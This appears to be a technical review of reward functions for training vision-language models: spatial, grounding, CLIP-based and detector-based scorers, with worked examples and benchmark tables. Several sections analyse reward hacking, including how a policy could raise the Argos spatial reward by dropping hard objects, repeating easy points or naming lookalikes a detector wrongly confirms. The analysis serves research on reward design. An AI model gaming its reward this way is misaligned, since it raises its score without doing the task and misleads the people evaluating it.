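R_acc is the accuracy score, τ is the threshold for passing the gate, and the three w's are weights. With equal weights, a response with an accuracy of 1, a spatial score of 0.5 and a reasoning score of 0.8 receives (1 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.77. A wrong answer receives only its accuracy score of 0, however good its points are. The gate is meant to stop noisy scores from pulling the policy away from correct answers.

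In training, Tan and colleagues set τ, w_A and w_G to 1 and w_R to 0.1, which gives the same response a reward of (1 + 0.5 + 0.08) / 2.1 = 0.75. With these settings, a right answer earns at least 0.48, so it always scores higher than a wrong one.

The table applies these weights to an invented group of four rollouts, each with a reasoning score of 0.8.

| Rollout | Answer | Points inside their masks | Reward | Advantage |
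|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | all | 0.99 | +1.25 |
| B | right | half | 0.75 | +0.71 |
| C | wrong | all | 0 | −0.98 |
| D | wrong | half | 0 | −0.98 |

GRPO treats C and D alike, although C located its objects better. If all four answers were wrong, they would all get zero reward, so the spatial reward only has an effect on questions the policy can already answer at least some of the time. When every rollout is right, only the spatial and reasoning scores separate them, so a detector error can determine which rollouts the update favours.

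### Whether combining scorers cancels their errors

Tan and colleagues also argue mathematically that several noisy scorers can together guide the policy towards good responses. Averaging independent measurements of the same thing reduces noise, but the three scores that Argos combines for a photograph measure different things, and only one measures location. If the detector misses a mug and a correct point scores 0, the accuracy and reasoning scores can't correct the mistake.

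The theorem makes a more limited claim. It defines one response as dominating another if its true scores are all higher by at least a margin δ. Each measured score is modelled as

R̂_i(a) = f(R_i(a)) + ε_i(a)

where R_i(a) is the true score of response a on measure i, f is an increasing function and ε_i(a) is a random error. The probability that a dominated response gets a total at least as high as the response that dominates it is then at most

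exp(−C · m), with C = (δ_f² / 4σ²) · (w_min² / w_max²)

Here m is the number of scorers, σ bounds the spread of the errors, δ_f is the smallest difference that the margin δ produces after applying f, and w_min and w_max are the smallest and largest weights. The probability shrinks as m grows.

The proof needs three assumptions about the errors:

- **Different scorers make independent errors on the same response.** The true scores may be correlated, but the errors may not. A dark photograph could easily break this by causing the detector and the teacher model to fail together.
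- **The average error is the same for every scorer and every response.** A constant bias then cancels out when two responses are compared. A detector that tends to miss small objects breaks this assumption, because it consistently marks down the responses that mention them. Adding more scorers with the same weakness would not help.
- **The errors on the two responses being compared are independent.** Tan and colleagues do not state this assumption, but their proof relies on it when it splits an expected value into a product. Rollouts about the same image go through the same detector, so their errors are often related. This gap can be repaired, because a standard inequality gives the same kind of bound without the assumption, with C half as large.

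The second assumption is the hardest to defend for a detector, whose mistakes depend on what it is asked to find.

Even if all three assumptions held, the bound would be too weak to be useful for Argos. Scores between 0 and 1 allow σ to be as high as 0.5. If δ_f is also 0.5 and the group has eight responses, the bound is 7 · exp(−C · m). Bringing it below 10% would take 17 scorers with equal weights, or about 1,700 with weights ranging from 0.1 to 1, as in the actual training. Argos combines only three scores. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect the reward to work, although the reward could still work because the bound is loose.

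The last step of the theorem also has a gap. It claims that the response with the highest total is probably optimal, meaning that no possible response dominates it, including responses outside the group. Consider three possible responses with two scores each and a margin of 0.2:

| Response | First score | Second score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Z | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

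X is optimal because no response can beat its perfect second score. If the policy samples X and Y but not Z, Y has the highest total even without noise, although Z dominates it. The proof rules out only domination by another response in the same group. The definition of optimal is also easy to meet, since a response with a single well-placed point has a spatial score of 1 and so can't be dominated.

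### What the spatial reward encourages

Two weaknesses follow from the formula for R_spatial. They are inferences from the formula, not findings that Tan and colleagues report.

First, a mean over points, like object precision, favours naming a few easy objects. A response that correctly marks only a keyboard scores 1, while one that also marks a mug, a cable and a half-hidden pen, and gets only the pen wrong, scores 0.75. Marking more objects doesn't in itself lower the expected score, since ten points that each have a 90% chance of being correct average 0.9, the same as one such point. But the policy can raise its mean by leaving out difficult objects or by marking easy ones repeatedly. Marking the keyboard twice more would raise the longer response's score from 3/4 to 5/6. The policy can also mention a doubtful object without giving it a point, so that the spatial reward doesn't check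 it.

The second weakness is that the detector searches for whatever label the policy wrote, and it may return a box even if the object is absent. If the policy wrote "handbag" and pointed at the shopping bag that Grounding DINO mistook for one, the point would probably score 1. Checking the location gives some protection, because the policy has to point to where the detector places the invented object. This helps least with lookalikes, which can mislead both models in the same way.

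The formula can also give correct points a score of 0. It uses one box per label, so if there are three mugs and the detector returns a box for the one on the left, a correct point on either of the others scores 0. A program could avoid this by accepting any box that matches the label.

### Comparing locations with stored references

Two later methods compare the locations the policy gives with references prepared before training, so the policy can't create a new reference by naming an object that isn't in the image.

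In *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma3-4B-IT to write either boxes or points in its reasoning. Their reference locations come from models, not people. They collected reasoning that led to correct answers and used a language model to list the objects it relied on. A VLM then searched for each object with SAM3, a segmenter that accepts short noun phrases. The VLM could inspect the masks, reject them or try another phrase, but it could not write coordinates itself. They dropped objects the VLM failed to locate, leaving 72,381 objects for 19,909 questions. The resulting masks are pseudo-labels, although they went through more checks than the output of a single detector query.

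During training, a small VLM matches the objects named by the policy to the stored ones, since the policy may use different words. In box mode, the score for each stored object is the IoU between the policy's boxes and the reference boxes. In point mode, it is an F1 score, which counts both misplaced and missing points:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of reference masks matched to a point, FP the number of unmatched points, and FN the number of unmatched masks. Each mask can be matched only once. If there are four mugs and the policy places two points on one mug and one on another, then TP is 2, FP is 1 and FN is 2, so the score is 4/7, or 0.57. Repeating an easy point therefore lowers this score, but it can raise the score in Argos.

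The final grounding score is the mean score over the stored objects, with 0 for any object the policy leaves out. The reward does not penalize extra objects, because the stored list may omit useful evidence, but it caps the number of location tags. This makes it resemble recall, whereas the Argos spatial reward resembles precision.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *iVGR*, used box annotations supplied with two image datasets, V\* and VisDrone. They do not say who drew the boxes. They do describe detector-made pseudo-labels as a way to reduce human effort, which suggests that people drew the existing ones. Their box reward is

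R_box = ½ × (mean best IoU for each reference box + mean best IoU for each predicted box)

The first half falls when the policy misses a reference object, and the second half falls when it adds a box that matches nothing. The formula compares only the boxes, so a correct box next to the wrong object name still gets full credit.

The next table shows the scores of four invented responses under all three rewards. The stored references are a keyboard, a mug and a lamp. The policy's keyboard box has an IoU of 0.8, and its keyboard point is correct. In the second response, the mug and lamp boxes have IoUs of 0.6 and 0.4, and the lamp point falls outside its mask. A point scores 0 if the detector finds nothing.

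| Objects the policy marks | Argos | *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, box mode | *iVGR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| keyboard | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| keyboard, mug, lamp | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| keyboard, invented monitor | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| keyboard, invented monitor that the detector "finds" where the policy points | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

Argos gives the shortest response a perfect score, while the other two rewards give a higher score to the more complete one. Argos penalises the invented monitor only if the detector does not also detect one. iVGR penalises it whether or not the detector does, and in *Thinking with Visual Grounding* the monitor does not affect the score.

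Both later rewards give credit for accurate boxes even when the answer is wrong. The policy can therefore learn where to look on questions it gets wrong, but a wrong answer can also score as high as, or higher than, a right one. In iVGR, correct format, a correct answer and perfect boxes are each worth 1, so a wrong answer with perfect boxes earns as much as a right answer with boxes that score 0. Zhang, Deng and colleagues normalise the grounding scores and the other rewards separately across each batch, then give the grounding scores half weight. If half the answers in a batch are right and the grounding scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, a wrong answer with perfect boxes scores higher than a right answer with no matching boxes, other things being equal.

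### How the 0.3 threshold works in iVGR

iVGR has an IoU threshold, but it does not apply to the box reward itself. The policy answers each question in two ways, with boxes in its reasoning and with text alone. The program saves the best response with boxes if its answer is right and its R_box is above 0.3. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, then compares the text-only reasoning with this saved response and gives a consistency reward:

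| Text-only reasoning compared with the saved response | Reward |
|---|---|
| same description of the image | 1.0 |
| omits details or adds new ones, but not both | 0.7 |
| omits details and adds new ones | 0.3 |
| contradicts it | 0 |

The aim is to transfer what the policy learns by locating objects to ordinary text reasoning. The judge does not see the image and is instructed to assume that the saved description is correct. A response with good boxes and the right answer can still contain a false statement, and text reasoning that correctly contradicts that statement would then receive no reward.

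About 77% of questions eventually had a saved response that met the threshold. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested thresholds from 0 to 0.4. Average accuracy was highest at 0.3 (72.4%) and lowest at 0.4 (70.7%). They attribute this to a trade-off in which a higher threshold gives better references but leaves more questions without one.

### Gains over answer-only training

The gains from rewarding location are small, and for points they are close to zero. Each score in the table is a method's average over its own tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

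| Method | Source of the references | Tests | Without location reward | With location reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argos, spatial term only | detector, during training | 8 | 52.3 | 52.5 |
| *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, boxes | SAM3 and a VLM, before training | 6 | 40.8 | 42.4 |
| *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, points | SAM3 and a VLM, before training | 6 | 42.2 | 42.1 |
| *iVGR*, responses with boxes only | dataset annotations | 5 | 69.1 | 71.1 |

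For Argos, Tan and colleagues trained three versions of a model from the same starting point on about 1,500 samples, then tested them on eight benchmarks covering spatial reasoning, planning by simulated robots and hallucination. Adding the spatial term to the answer reward improved four scores, lowered three and left one unchanged, and no score moved by more than 1.1 points. Adding the reasoning term as well raised the average to 53.3, a larger gain than the spatial term gave, even though the reasoning term had a tenth of the weight.

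| Test | Answer only | Answer and spatial | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK (visual perception) | 55.8 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| MindCube (spatial reasoning) | 36.3 | 36.3 | 37.2 |
| CV-Bench (spatial relations, counting and depth) | 77.5 | 76.9 | 79.5 |
| EB-Alfred (household tasks) | 13.1 | 14.0 | 14.3 |
| EB-Habitat (rearranging objects) | 18.4 | 17.8 | 18.8 |

These differences may be partly chance. EB-Alfred has about 300 tasks, so the 0.9-point gain from the spatial term is about three tasks. The main Argos model, trained on about 4,500 samples, scored 56.0 on BLINK, below the 57.6 from the small experiment. Changing the training data can evidently matter as much as changing the reward.

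The stronger claim about Argos is that it keeps the model's points accurate. Tan and colleagues trained two versions on a small set of counting questions, one with Argos and one with only the answer reward, and tested both on 1,500 samples of a different kind. Without Argos, the accuracy of the points fell rapidly, and performance on the validation set also dropped. They plot these results but give no numbers in the text. They conclude that models "invariably collapse to ungrounded solutions" without the check, and that Argos reduces reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the task better).

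The first conclusion is plausible, since an answer-only reward does nothing to keep the policy's points accurate. But one small comparison is weak support for "invariably". If the accuracy of the points was measured with the same tools that Argos uses as a reward, the result shows only that training maintained the score it rewarded. The evidence for reward hacking is weaker, because a drop on unfamiliar questions could equally come from overfitting to counting or from forgetting other skills, and Tan and colleagues discuss the result under the heading of forgetting.

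Zhang, Deng and colleagues provide the cleanest test of a location reward, because the runs they compare both write boxes and are rewarded for correct formatting, but only one is also rewarded for accurate boxes. The accuracy reward improved all six scores by 0.5 to 2.8 points, with the largest gain on MultihopSpatial, a test of multi-step spatial reasoning (from 34.9% to 37.7%). When they repeated the experiment with points instead of boxes, two scores rose and four fell. They suggest that points give a coarser signal, because moving a point within an object does not change its score, whereas IoU changes whenever a box shifts. The Argos spatial reward is coarse in the same way, which may help explain its small effect.

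Points did about as well without a location reward (42.2) as boxes did with one (42.4), so most of the benefit in this study may come from writing locations at all. The comparison with text-only training is misleading evidence for this, because almost any stable training would look like a large improvement over the failed text-only run. That model's responses kept getting shorter during reinforcement learning, and it scored 4.8% on MultihopSpatial, compared with 22.7% for the original model.

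The two-point gain for iVGR in the table has a different problem. It comes from comparing a model trained on text alone with one that wrote boxes and was rewarded for their accuracy, so it can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of writing boxes. Training on both kinds of response, with the consistency reward and the saved references, raises the average to 72.4, 3.3 points above answer-only training. Good locations account for only part of this gain. When Zhang, Zhong and colleagues deliberately used saved responses with an IoU below 0.1, the average was still 71.5, compared with 71.0 without the consistency reward.

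Better answers did not always come with better boxes either. Compared with training on box responses alone, the full method raised accuracy on HR8K, a test with very high-resolution images, from 72.1% to 74.3%, but lowered average IoU from 27.0% to 24.1%. On TreeBench, a harder test of locating details, it raised both.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also found that the trained models often answer better without boxes. Their model averaged 72.4 with text reasoning and 71.5 with boxes. Two earlier models trained to locate objects, DeepEyes and TreeVGR, each gained one point on average when prompted to reason in text. Locations may therefore be more useful during training than afterwards, but without them, readers lose a direct way to check which part of the image each statement refers to.

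## Rewards from image-text matching scores

A location reward checks the objects in a sentence one at a time. It can confirm that a photograph contains a mug and a keyboard, but not that the mug is blue or to the right of the keyboard. An image-text matching model scores the whole sentence and needs no boxes or list of object names. In principle, its score also reflects colours, actions and relations, but in practice much of the detail in a sentence has little effect on the score.

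### How CLIP scores a text

CLIP consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns the image into a vector, and a text encoder turns the text into another vector of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between the text vector c and the image vector v:

cos(c, v) = (c · v) / (‖c‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. Training raises the cosine between an image and its own caption and lowers it between that image and the captions of other images.

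Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used this cosine to grade captions without comparing them to captions written by people. Their formula is

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 · max(cos(c, v), 0)

The observed cosines ranged from about 0 to 0.4, and multiplying them by 2.5 stretches them to roughly fill the range from 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.30 becomes 0.75, but this does not mean that the caption has a 75% chance of being true. CLIPScore correlated slightly better with one set of human ratings than the best earlier metric that uses human-written captions did (51.2 against 50.1). It is also fast, scoring about 4,000 captions a minute on one consumer graphics card.

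CLIP encodes images and text separately, so it never compares a particular word with a particular part of the image. Models such as BLIP add a matching head that processes the two together. Attention adds information from the image patches to each word's vector, and a small classifier then gives the probability that the text and image belong together. Such a network can learn to relate "left of" to the positions of two objects, but it isn't guaranteed to. It also has to process every image-text pair from scratch, whereas CLIP can encode an image once and reuse the vector for every rollout.

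### Ranking captions into preference pairs

The simplest way to train on CLIP scores is to turn them into preference pairs for DPO. Ouali, Bulat and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP-DPO*, had small VLMs write several captions for each image in a pool of 2.9 million. They scored every caption with CLIP, on a scale where a cosine of 0.28 counts as 28, and then filtered the results:

1. They discarded general captions that scored below about 28.
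2. They removed long captions, because CLIP learned mainly from short text.
3. They paired captions of the same image if their lengths were similar and their scores differed by more than about 2 points.
4. They kept the pair with the largest difference for each image.

This gave about 700,000 caption pairs. Another 50,000 pairs each contain a right and a wrong answer to a question about the image. A language model wrote both answers from the captions, and CLIP was used only to filter out poor examples.

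CLIP-DPO rejects a caption because another caption scored higher, whereas the detector-based method SENTINEL rejects a sentence because two detectors failed to find an object it mentions in the image. A caption that CLIP-DPO rejects may therefore be true. In one of the printed pairs, the preferred caption is "An Apple computer with a laptop computer sitting on a desk" and the rejected one is "A laptop and a desktop computer are sitting on a desk", and both could describe the same desk. Training on this pair teaches the policy to mention the brand or use a certain wording, which may be useful but has little to do with hallucination.

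### Correcting a self-assigned reward

In self-rewarding training, a model scores its own responses and learns from the best and worst of them. A VLM that relies too heavily on language patterns may give high scores to fluent inventions. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, therefore added a CLIP score to the model's own score. For each sentence s, the reward is

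R(s) = 0.9 · R_I(s) + 0.1 · R_T(s)

R_I is the CLIP cosine similarity multiplied by 100, with negative values set to 0. R_T is the probability the policy assigns to the sentence, calculated as the product of its token probabilities.

The policy generates each response one sentence at a time, sampling several candidates for each sentence. The program continues from the candidates with the highest and lowest rewards. The finished responses with the highest and lowest total rewards become the preferred and rejected texts in a DPO pair. Zhou and colleagues ran this cycle three times on about 13,000 images and prompts.

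As printed, the formula gives the policy's own score almost no effect on the reward. A 15-token sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has an R_T of 0.035, while a cosine of 0.25 gives an R_I of 25. After weighting, these contribute 0.0035 and 22.5. Even the highest possible R_T would add only as much to the reward as an increase of about 0.001 in the cosine. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) lists the method among self-rewarding approaches, but the printed formula is close to a pure CLIP reward.

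The results do not fit that interpretation. Zhou and colleagues trained two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 using each part of the reward alone and both together, and averaged the scores across their benchmarks.

| Reward | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 66.6 | 68.1 |
| policy's own score only | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| CLIP only | 67.5 | 69.2 |
| both | 72.4 | 72.0 |

If the policy's own score had little effect, the last two rows should be almost the same. The code may scale the two scores differently from the formula, or results may vary a lot between training runs. Either way, CLIP alone added only about one point.

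The total also favours responses with more sentences, because the scores it adds up are almost always positive. Three sentences that score 25 each total 75, while four that score 22 each total 88, even if the fourth describes something that is not in the image. Averaging the scores would avoid this.

### Choosing sentences while the model writes

The same score can guide a VLM without further training. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Robust Local Perception Search* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method as a baseline. The VLM samples four candidates for the next sentence, a program keeps the one with the highest CLIP score, and the process repeats for up to ten steps.

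Their own method, Local Perception Search (LPS), first prompts the VLM to list the objects in the top, bottom, left and right of the image. It then scores each candidate by both CLIP and its similarity to this list. The table compares the two on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, and on captions for 500 COCO images.

| Model | POPE accuracy, CLIP only | POPE accuracy, LPS | Captions with a hallucinated object, CLIP only | Captions with a hallucinated object, LPS |
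|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.8% | 84.5% | 24.0% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 86.0% | 86.6% | 24.0% | 22.2% |
| Phi 3.5 Vision | 82.7% | 84.1% | 22.2% | 21.2% |

LPS does better throughout, though for Phi the difference is only five captions out of 500. The comparison leaves out the models' ordinary output, so it does not show whether choosing sentences with CLIP helps at all.

A further experiment, with deliberately distorted images, gives a rough idea of CLIP's effect. Gao and colleagues varied the number of candidates. With only one candidate, and so no selection, Qwen scored 46.8, Llama 76.1 and Phi 62.2. With the CLIP baseline, under the milder of two distortions, they scored 47.7, 78.0 and 61.4 respectively. CLIP therefore appears to have helped Qwen and Llama slightly and hurt Phi.

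The same experiment weakens the case for LPS. The paper describes its set-up as using four candidates. With four, LPS scored 47.7 for Qwen and 78.0 for Llama, the same as CLIP alone. The higher scores for LPS in the main comparison on distorted images match those it got with six candidates.

### CLIP scores in reinforcement learning

CLIP rewards seem to be rare in reinforcement learning for reasoning. The closest example is *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026), which applies a CLIP reward to the part of a model's output that describes a video. The simpler of the reward's two versions compares the whole description with each sampled frame and takes the highest cosine similarity. The other splits the description into sentences, averages the similarities of the best-matching frames for each sentence, and averages the results over all sentences.

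Suppose the description has two sentences and the program uses the two best frames for each. If the first sentence has cosines of 0.30 and 0.28 and the second has 0.22 and 0.20, the sentence scores are 0.29 and 0.21, and the reward is their average, 0.25. This version suits descriptions of events that happen at different times, since each sentence can match different frames.

Other uses of CLIP with GRPO are further from reasoning. *GRPO-TTA* (2026) adapts an image classifier to unlabeled test images. The reward is the CLIPScore of a short description of each likely class, which is the kind of text CLIP handles best. Average accuracy over ten datasets rises from 64.6% for CLIP to 70.5%.

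*Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (2025) uses CLIP to train an image generator and gives a more general argument for using it as a reward. CLIP is known to be weak at counting and at attaching attributes to the right object, but GRPO only compares samples within a group, so the reward only needs to rank those samples correctly. As evidence, the paper reports that in a test of ten counting prompts, CLIP gave the highest scores to prompts with the correct count.

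The argument is sound, but ranking is harder in reasoning. A reasoning policy produces different texts for one fixed image, whereas an image generator produces different pictures for one fixed prompt. Differences in the texts' length, style and wording can change the CLIP score, as can differences in their truth.

GRPO can also magnify tiny differences in reward. If four rollouts have CLIP scores of 0.304, 0.303, 0.302 and 0.301 and no other reward, their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These match the advantages in the first section's example, where the rewards ranged from 0 to 1.5. Adding an answer reward prevents this when some answers are right and others wrong, but not when all four are right.

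### False statements that keep a high score

CLIP's accuracy in ranking true texts above false ones depends on the kind of error in the false text. Hessel and colleagues tested it on 32,000 COCO captions in which one noun had been swapped for a similar one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIP scored the true caption higher 87.2% of the time. People reach about 92% on a similar task in which they see one caption at a time.

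Ouali and colleagues used longer captions and had GPT-4 make them false by adding an object, changing an attribute or changing a relation. They kept only the false captions to which LLaVA-1.5-7B assigned a higher likelihood than the original, which left 61 with an added object, 76 with a changed attribute and 119 with a changed relation.

| Test | Error in the caption | True caption scores higher |
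|---|---|---|
| Hessel and colleagues | one noun swapped | 87.2% |
| Ouali and colleagues | object added | 83% |
| Ouali and colleagues | attribute or relation changed | at least 59% |
| random guessing | any | 50% |

With so few captions, 59% is hard to distinguish from guessing. The selection makes the test harder but also more relevant, because a VLM is likely to make these mistakes.

One example in CLIP-DPO shows a black dog in an orange vest. The correct caption describes it as "standing on the grass", and the false one changes only "standing" to "sitting". Ouali and colleagues do not report the two scores, but suppose the cosines were 0.312 and 0.308, which give CLIPScores of 0.78 and 0.77. A search that picks the highest-scoring sentence would choose correctly by a narrow margin. CLIP-DPO would discard the pair because the scores differ by 0.4 points on its scale, and the minimum is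 about 2. This filter removes unreliable comparisons, but it probably also removes most examples of this kind of error from the training data.

CLIP's training probably explains this. The model learns to distinguish an image's caption from captions of other images, and the objects are usually enough for that. It rarely needs to distinguish "a plate on a cup" from "a cup on a plate". Consistent with this, Hessel and colleagues also found that CLIPScore agreed with people's choice between two human-written captions 99.3% of the time when one was wrong for the image, but only 56.5% of the time when both were correct.

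Negation is probably difficult for the same reason. Web captions seldom mention what is missing from a picture, so CLIP has had few examples from which to learn that "no monitor" and "a monitor" describe different images.

#### Adding a false detail

*Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) examines an error especially relevant to hallucination. Adding one plausible but false detail to a short, correct description should lower the matching score, but can raise it with CLIP-type models. For the photograph of the desk, "a desk with a keyboard and a monitor" might score higher than "a desk with a keyboard", presumably because a monitor fits the scene.

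Swapping a noun is easier to detect because it removes a correct word as well as adding a false one. A VLM that hallucinates often keeps the correct words and adds false ones, so the 87.2% may overestimate how well CLIP would perform as a reward. CLIP still handled most of the added objects correctly in the test by Ouali and colleagues.

#### Long texts

CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, and many reasoning chains are several hundred tokens long. If a program cuts off the excess, a false statement after the cut does not affect the score. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by limiting each new sentence to 74 tokens and scoring it separately.

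Scoring sentences separately has its own drawbacks. A sentence that refers back to earlier text means little on its own. Averaging the scores also dilutes errors. If one sentence in ten is false and its cosine is 0.20 instead of 0.28, the average falls by only 0.008, and an ordinary change of wording could easily have a larger effect.

#### Newer matching models

Stronger matching models make better scorers. When Ouali and colleagues used an original CLIP model, ViT-L/14, to choose the pairs, their smallest policy scored 79.8 on the hallucination test AMBER, down from 81.4 before training. With three newer or larger scorers, it scored between 84.3 and 85.3. The original CLIP model may have done worse because it made more mistakes, or because it belongs to the same family as the policy's image encoder. If both miss the same details, its scores would not correct those errors. This second explanation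 is less certain, because Zhou and colleagues also matched CLIP's image encoder to the policy's and still reported gains.

### Combining match strength with location

A detector can supply the location that a matching score lacks. One simple way to combine the two is to add their weighted scores, as Sun and colleagues did with TagCLIP and two detectors.

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, combine how strongly an object's name matches the image with how consistently a detector locates it. Their method, SSAV, takes both signals from OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary detector that scores how well each region of an image matches a text, so it does not use a separate matching model. SSAV therefore checks only whether objects exist, not their relations or attributes.

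For a mug, SSAV sends the detector four queries: "mug", "a photo of mug", "an image containing mug" and "mug in the scene". The semantic score S_sem is the average score of the best box for each query. The spatial score is

S_spa = ρ · u · d

- **ρ** is the share of queries whose best boxes form the largest overlapping group. Two boxes are linked if their IoU is at least 0.5.
- **u** is the average IoU between the boxes in that group, or 0.25 if the group has only one box.
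- **d** measures how clearly the best box beats the second-best box for the same query, averaged over the group. It is 0.5 if they score the same and 0.9 if they score 0.5 and 0.1.

The final score is the geometric mean, √(S_sem · S_spa), which is low if either part is low. The table shows three invented cases with the same semantic score.

| Image | S_sem | ρ | u | d | S_spa | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
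| one mug, and three of the four queries find it | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| two mugs, and two queries find each | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| no mug, and the boxes are in four different places | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The semantic score alone would not distinguish these three cases. The spatial score separates the real mug from the false match, but it also penalizes an image with two real mugs. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this weakness with repeated objects and expect similar problems with small or partly hidden ones.

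#### What SSAV gains

SSAV works at inference, without training the VLM or the detector. For a yes-or-no question, it shifts the VLM's preference between the two answers according to the final score. For a caption, it deletes or neutralises objects whose score is below a threshold.

Ren and colleagues tested each part on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The yes-or-no questions in the table come from a difficult subset of POPE, which asks about objects that are missing from the image but often occur with the ones shown. The captions describe 500 COCO images.

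| Version | Accuracy on yes-or-no questions | Captions with a hallucinated object | Object mentions that are hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM alone | 77.7% | 49.4% | 13.8% |
| one query | 80.2% | not tested | not tested |
| semantic score only | 80.5% | 33.0% | 8.8% |
| spatial score only | 81.2% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| both | 82.0% | 32.8% | 8.2% |
| deleting the same number of objects at random | not tested | 43.4% | 12.5% |

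Most of the benefit comes from using a detector at all. On the questions, a single query accounts for 2.5 of the 4.2 points gained. On captions, adding the spatial score to the semantic score removes hallucinations from only one more caption in 500, though it lowers the share of hallucinated mentions slightly further. Random deletion (last row) helps much less than SSAV, so SSAV does more than shorten captions.

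SSAV achieves these gains but also rejects some real objects. Averaged over three datasets, accuracy rose by 3.2 points on POPE's hardest questions but fell by 1.8 points on the easiest, which ask about randomly chosen absent objects. In the captions, SSAV rejected 464 object claims. Of the 1,531 claims that Ren and colleagues could clearly classify, only 373 were hallucinated, so SSAV must have rejected dozens of real objects.

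SSAV adds about 16% to the time needed to write and check a caption. Using it as a training reward would take more compute, because every object in every rollout would need four detector runs. Four queries to the same detector would also be a weaker safeguard than four different detectors. If OWL-ViT cannot recognise an object, rewording the query is unlikely to help, and if it consistently mistakes a shopping bag for a handbag, all four queries may return the same wrong box.

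## Which objects detectors miss or invent

Detectors make far more mistakes on some objects than on others. A detector-based reward is therefore fairly reliable when the policy names cars and dogs in ordinary photographs, but much less reliable when it names surgical tools, figures in a painting or an object that is not there.

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of detectors. The paper's model, Meta's segmenter of the same name, takes a short noun phrase and returns a box and a mask for every matching object. To test it, Carion and colleagues built SA-Co, a group of benchmarks that pair images with phrases. Most of the phrases do not apply to the image they are paired with.

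Their recognition score measures how well a detector decides whether the phrase applies to an image. It is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions, 0 for decisions unrelated to the truth and −1 for decisions that are always wrong. Their location score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the detector's masks match masks from human annotators. It uses only images where the phrase applies.

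In SA-Co/Gold, the main benchmark, 84% of the phrases name objects that are not in the paired image. Grounding DINO has an average recognition score of 0.15, and SAM 3 has an average of 0.82. A hypothetical detector would score about 0.15 if it reported finding 60% of the present objects and 40% of the absent ones, and about 0.82 if it reported 85% of the present objects and 3% of the absent ones. Other combinations of errors could produce the same scores.

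The table gives recognition scores by kind of image or phrase. OWLv2 is a successor to OWL-ViT, the detector in SSAV.

| Images or phrases | Grounding DINO | OWLv2 | SAM 3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crowded scenes | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| phrases with attributes | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| food and drink | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| first-person video | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.62 | not tested |
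| museum art | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.66 | not tested |
| plant and animal species | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.82 | not tested |
| undersea life | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.86 | not tested |

This comparison favors SAM 3, because Carion and colleagues trained it on images from all of these sources, and only 7% of the phrases in SA-Co/Gold were new to it. They also used the smallest version of Grounding DINO for this table, although a larger version did only slightly better. On a combined score for recognizing objects and locating them with boxes, the smallest version scored 3.4 out of 100, the larger version 6.0, and SAM 3 55.7.

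Grounding DINO's results also depend on how many phrases it receives at once. Carion and colleagues sent it 30 at a time because this worked much better than sending them one by one. A reward program that queries each name separately, to stop the labels from merging, may therefore get worse results than theirs.

### Error rates by kind of object

**Rare categories** are a serious weakness of Grounding DINO. On COCO's 80 common categories, its average precision (a standard 0-to-100 score for finding objects and placing boxes) was 45.7, compared with 56.4 for SAM 3. On LVIS, which has about 1,200 categories, Grounding DINO fell to 20.5, while SAM 3 scored 53.6.

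**Small, hidden and crowded objects** are difficult for detectors in general (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025, *Object detection with multimodal large vision-language models*). In crowded scenes, Grounding DINO had a location score of 3.4 and SAM 3 had 67.7. Part of this gap arises because the score counts every instance, so a detector that finds 5 of 40 people scores low. A reward that only checks whether a person is present needs just one box.

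SAM 3 also has trouble with some of these objects. Its average precision was 20.9 on a set of drone photographs of maritime scenes, compared with an average of 61.0 over thirteen datasets. Objects in such photographs are usually small, but the viewpoint is also unusual, so size may not be the only cause. In *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) tested the model on COD10K, a set of photographs of camouflaged animals. When they queried each animal by name, SAM 3 found nothing in about a third of the images.

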